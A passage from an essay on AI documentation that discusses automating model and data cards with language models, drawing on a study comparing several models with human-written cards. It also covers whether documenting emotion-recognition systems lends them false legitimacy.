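Many of Heger and colleagues' participants wanted software to fill in the form. Gebru and colleagues oppose this because writing the answers is meant to make creators think. Some participants did find the exercise thought-provoking, but most of the answers were short, so writing by hand doesn't guarantee reflection. Copying old text is also a bad form of automation, and Winecoff and Bogen report that some practitioners do it to save time, even when the text describes a different system.

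Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, tested whether language models could do better. Their software breaks a card into 31 questions. For each one, it searches the model's research paper and the description in its code repository for relevant passages, and then writes an answer. People rated a sample of 50 model cards without a perfect card to compare them with. Higher scores are better:

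| Quality | Written by people | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.24 | 2.50 |
| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 4.51 | 1.84 |
| Objectivity | 2.03 | 7.16 | 5.23 | 2.12 |
| Understandability | 2.49 | 7.11 | 4.99 | 2.09 |

The best model wrote far more complete cards than people did, with almost the same accuracy. The human cards had been written with some care, since staff at Hugging Face had rewritten them. The weaker models were much less accurate, and Liu and colleagues warn that the software can invent facts or repeat exaggerated claims from a paper. The models they tested are now more than two years old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

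A better model still can't find information that nobody wrote down. If nobody recorded who annotated an emotion dataset, an accurate model has to output "unknown", and an inaccurate one may produce a plausible group of annotators. Limitations are often missing too. Of 2,495 human-written cards that Liu and colleagues searched, only 30.54% mentioned a weakness or limitation, and 15.23% mentioned bias.

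The generated cards also tended to exceed 4,000 words. One participant in a study that Winecoff and Bogen cite expected to lose patience after searching for 30 to 40 seconds. A long card could therefore be less useful despite being more complete, unless it begins with the few facts readers need most.

Winecoff and Bogen suggest that software extract facts such as the size of a dataset and the training settings, while people explain why they made the dataset and what its limits are. For emotion data, a program could count the labels in each age group, find duplicate images and check whether the same person appears in the training and test data. Someone from the project should explain what the labels mean and which uses would be unsafe. They should do this before the project collects any data, because even an excellent datasheet generated afterwards can't add a question to a consent form that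 people have already signed.

This division would keep most of the benefit Gebru and colleagues want, with less work. A person would still need to check the result, because an error in an automated process can reappear in every later version of the card.

### Whether documentation makes bad systems respectable

A more basic objection is that some emotion-recognition systems shouldn't exist, and that documenting them makes them look legitimate. A card with confidence intervals and results for 36 groups looks like the specification of a measuring instrument, which encourages buyers to check whether the errors are equal and overlook whether a face can show what the product claims. A system that rejected job applicants for looking unenthusiastic could have identical error rates for every group and still be wrong to use. Mohammad's ethics sheet covers both dangers in separate entries, on harms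 that occur when a system works as designed and on "ethics washing".

Mitchell and colleagues meant cards to accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks. But the template doesn't require developers to report that decision or the reasons for it. A buyer may therefore take a card as a sign that someone approved the system, even if the developer only filled in a form. Some practitioners told Winecoff and Bogen that readers who knew little about AI might similarly mistake a description of safety tests for a guarantee of safety.

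Defenders of documentation reply that people need evidence to refuse a system. A hospital can reject a product more easily if its card shows that the labels came from actors, and a regulator can enforce a legal ban more easily if the supplier has stated the intended use in writing. Without documents, people outside the company may see only the supplier's sales presentation.

Evidence has contributed to decisions to oppose or withdraw emotion recognition. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, called for a ban on its use in important decisions about people's lives, citing doubts about its scientific basis. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion inference from its Face service, citing the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences would generalise across regions and groups, and privacy concerns. Testing by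 group can supply evidence on generalisation. The concern about scientific consensus came from psychologists, and an ordinary model card has no heading that would require a developer to address it.

Someone also needs the authority to act on the evidence. Winecoff and Bogen describe an ethnographic study in which people who labelled data recognised that identity is complicated, but their organisation still put race into a few fixed categories because of business demands. Engineers in the same position could document every weakness of an emotion model, and their company could still release it. Recording the release decision on the card, with the name of the person responsible and the objections they overruled, would at least make it harder to present the card as an approval.

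It is hard to find out how often documentation stops a bad system, because public model cards describe released models. If a team drafts a card, sees that its labels can't support the intended use and abandons the project, outsiders will probably never see the card. The public record therefore overrepresents the cases in which documentation failed to prevent a release.
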